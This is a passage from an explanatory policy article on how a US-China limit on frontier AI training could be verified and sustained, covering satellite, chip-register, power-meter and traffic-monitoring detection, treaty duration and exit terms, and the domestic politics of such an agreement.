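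10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is 10,000 chips for 29 days. The table shows how inspectors might detect it.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A building with enough cooling for the chips | Smaller sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Chips that nobody declared |
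| Power meter | The rhythm of a training run | Which model the company is training |
| Device that records traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the company's declaration | Data that passes along unmonitored connections |
| Security features in the chips | A log of the work itself | Tampering by the chip's maker |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever loyal or frightened staff conceal |

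This run would need a site close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site using China's less efficient chips would be easier to spot, because the same computing power would need about 21 MW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus. But 1,000 H100s could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the same 29 days, and satellites might well miss a site that small.

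A register would help only if it were nearly complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The hidden run would need 0.2% of the other 4.5 million. Governments have better information than Epoch AI, and tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones because a few factories make the most advanced chips.

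A power meter inside a declared site could help detect AI training. During training, chips typically alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that finds this rhythm in readings taken at least twice a second. In simulations, the software caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

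Disguising the rhythm is possible but takes much more compute. With the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, 13% of simulated runs escaped detection over a day. In small experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute. If the same were true for a large model, the 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

These results come from simulated data centres, and real ones may be messier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. At the 1% false-alarm rate, a site checked every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. For checks using a full day of data, Kimpson and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%, which would still mean one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites.

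The hidden run would also be harder to detect at a large site. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, so a company could do the run with less than 1% of the site's capacity. A run at MIRI's ceiling would take the whole site under 40 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost all of a large site's work, almost all the time. They could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check that the results and power use matched.

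Neither country would trust checking equipment that the other had built. Washington wouldn't accept a log produced by Huawei's chips, and Beijing already distrusts Nvidia's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but it only outlines the design. Baker and colleagues think such methods could plausibly work eventually, but warn that it will probably be possible to evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation than these technical methods.

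### How long a limit could last

A limit would get harder to sustain even if both countries obeyed it, because each would keep adding chips and could advance faster if it cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which pause development. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but if it resumed two years later, it would need less than six. The leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

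With Gan's illustrative numbers, an agreement stays worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than either period. Growth in computing power drives Gan's result, so limits on new chips should help, and MIRI's draft allows for them.

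Negotiators would also have to decide how the limit ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment and found none that set out when its work would be finished. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development.

A country leaving early would have to give four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has needed to build a frontier data centre. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and would also require the departing country to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. That would make leaving safer for everyone else but make governments more reluctant to join.

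### Would a limit serve both countries?

The case for limiting development starts from the claim that both countries would lose if either built an AI that nobody could control. Neither can prevent that by holding back alone, because the other might continue. Both would therefore be better off holding back together, as long as each could catch the other cheating in time and make its own companies obey.

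Many AI researchers accept that the danger from AI is serious, but both presidents are promoting the technology as though its benefits outweigh the danger. A leader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny has little reason to accept foreign inspectors.

Because the United States is ahead, an equal limit on AI development would seem to each country to favor the other. Washington would see a ceiling as wasting its advantage in chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up the country's technological lead. China would have to accept staying permanently behind the models American companies already have. It might ask for chips or access to those models in return, which Washington would be reluctant to give.

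However, the US lead may make talks easier to start. Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Kyle Chan told AFP that confidence in the lead gives Trump more room to approve discussions, The Straits Times reported. That confidence could disappear if a Chinese model took first place.

Inspections, like promises, require trust. To prove that it isn't training a banned AI model, a company may have to reveal its code, data and data centre layout, which would help a spy or a saboteur. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this security risk, so it probably makes an agreement look easier than it would be.

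Domestic politics may be an even greater obstacle. In the United States, a treaty would need Senate approval while the largest technology companies are investing heavily on the assumption that models will keep improving. Finke cites polls suggesting the American public might support limits, but no law has resulted. China's leaders could more easily order their companies to stop, though the same control would make it easier to order a secret exception.

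Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The evidence supports him on a treaty that limits training, because the two governments have not even defined their minimum guardrails and the technology for checking a limit isn't ready. Rules against misuse are more realistic because they would be less burdensome and wouldn't require either country to stop improving its models.

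A disaster could change that judgement quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to rapid cooperation, even between rivals. But even with the political will, a working verification system would take time to build. The two governments could start developing one now without agreeing on any limit. For example, they could fit the same type of power meter at one data centre in each country and test whether both sides can tell when each centre is training a model.
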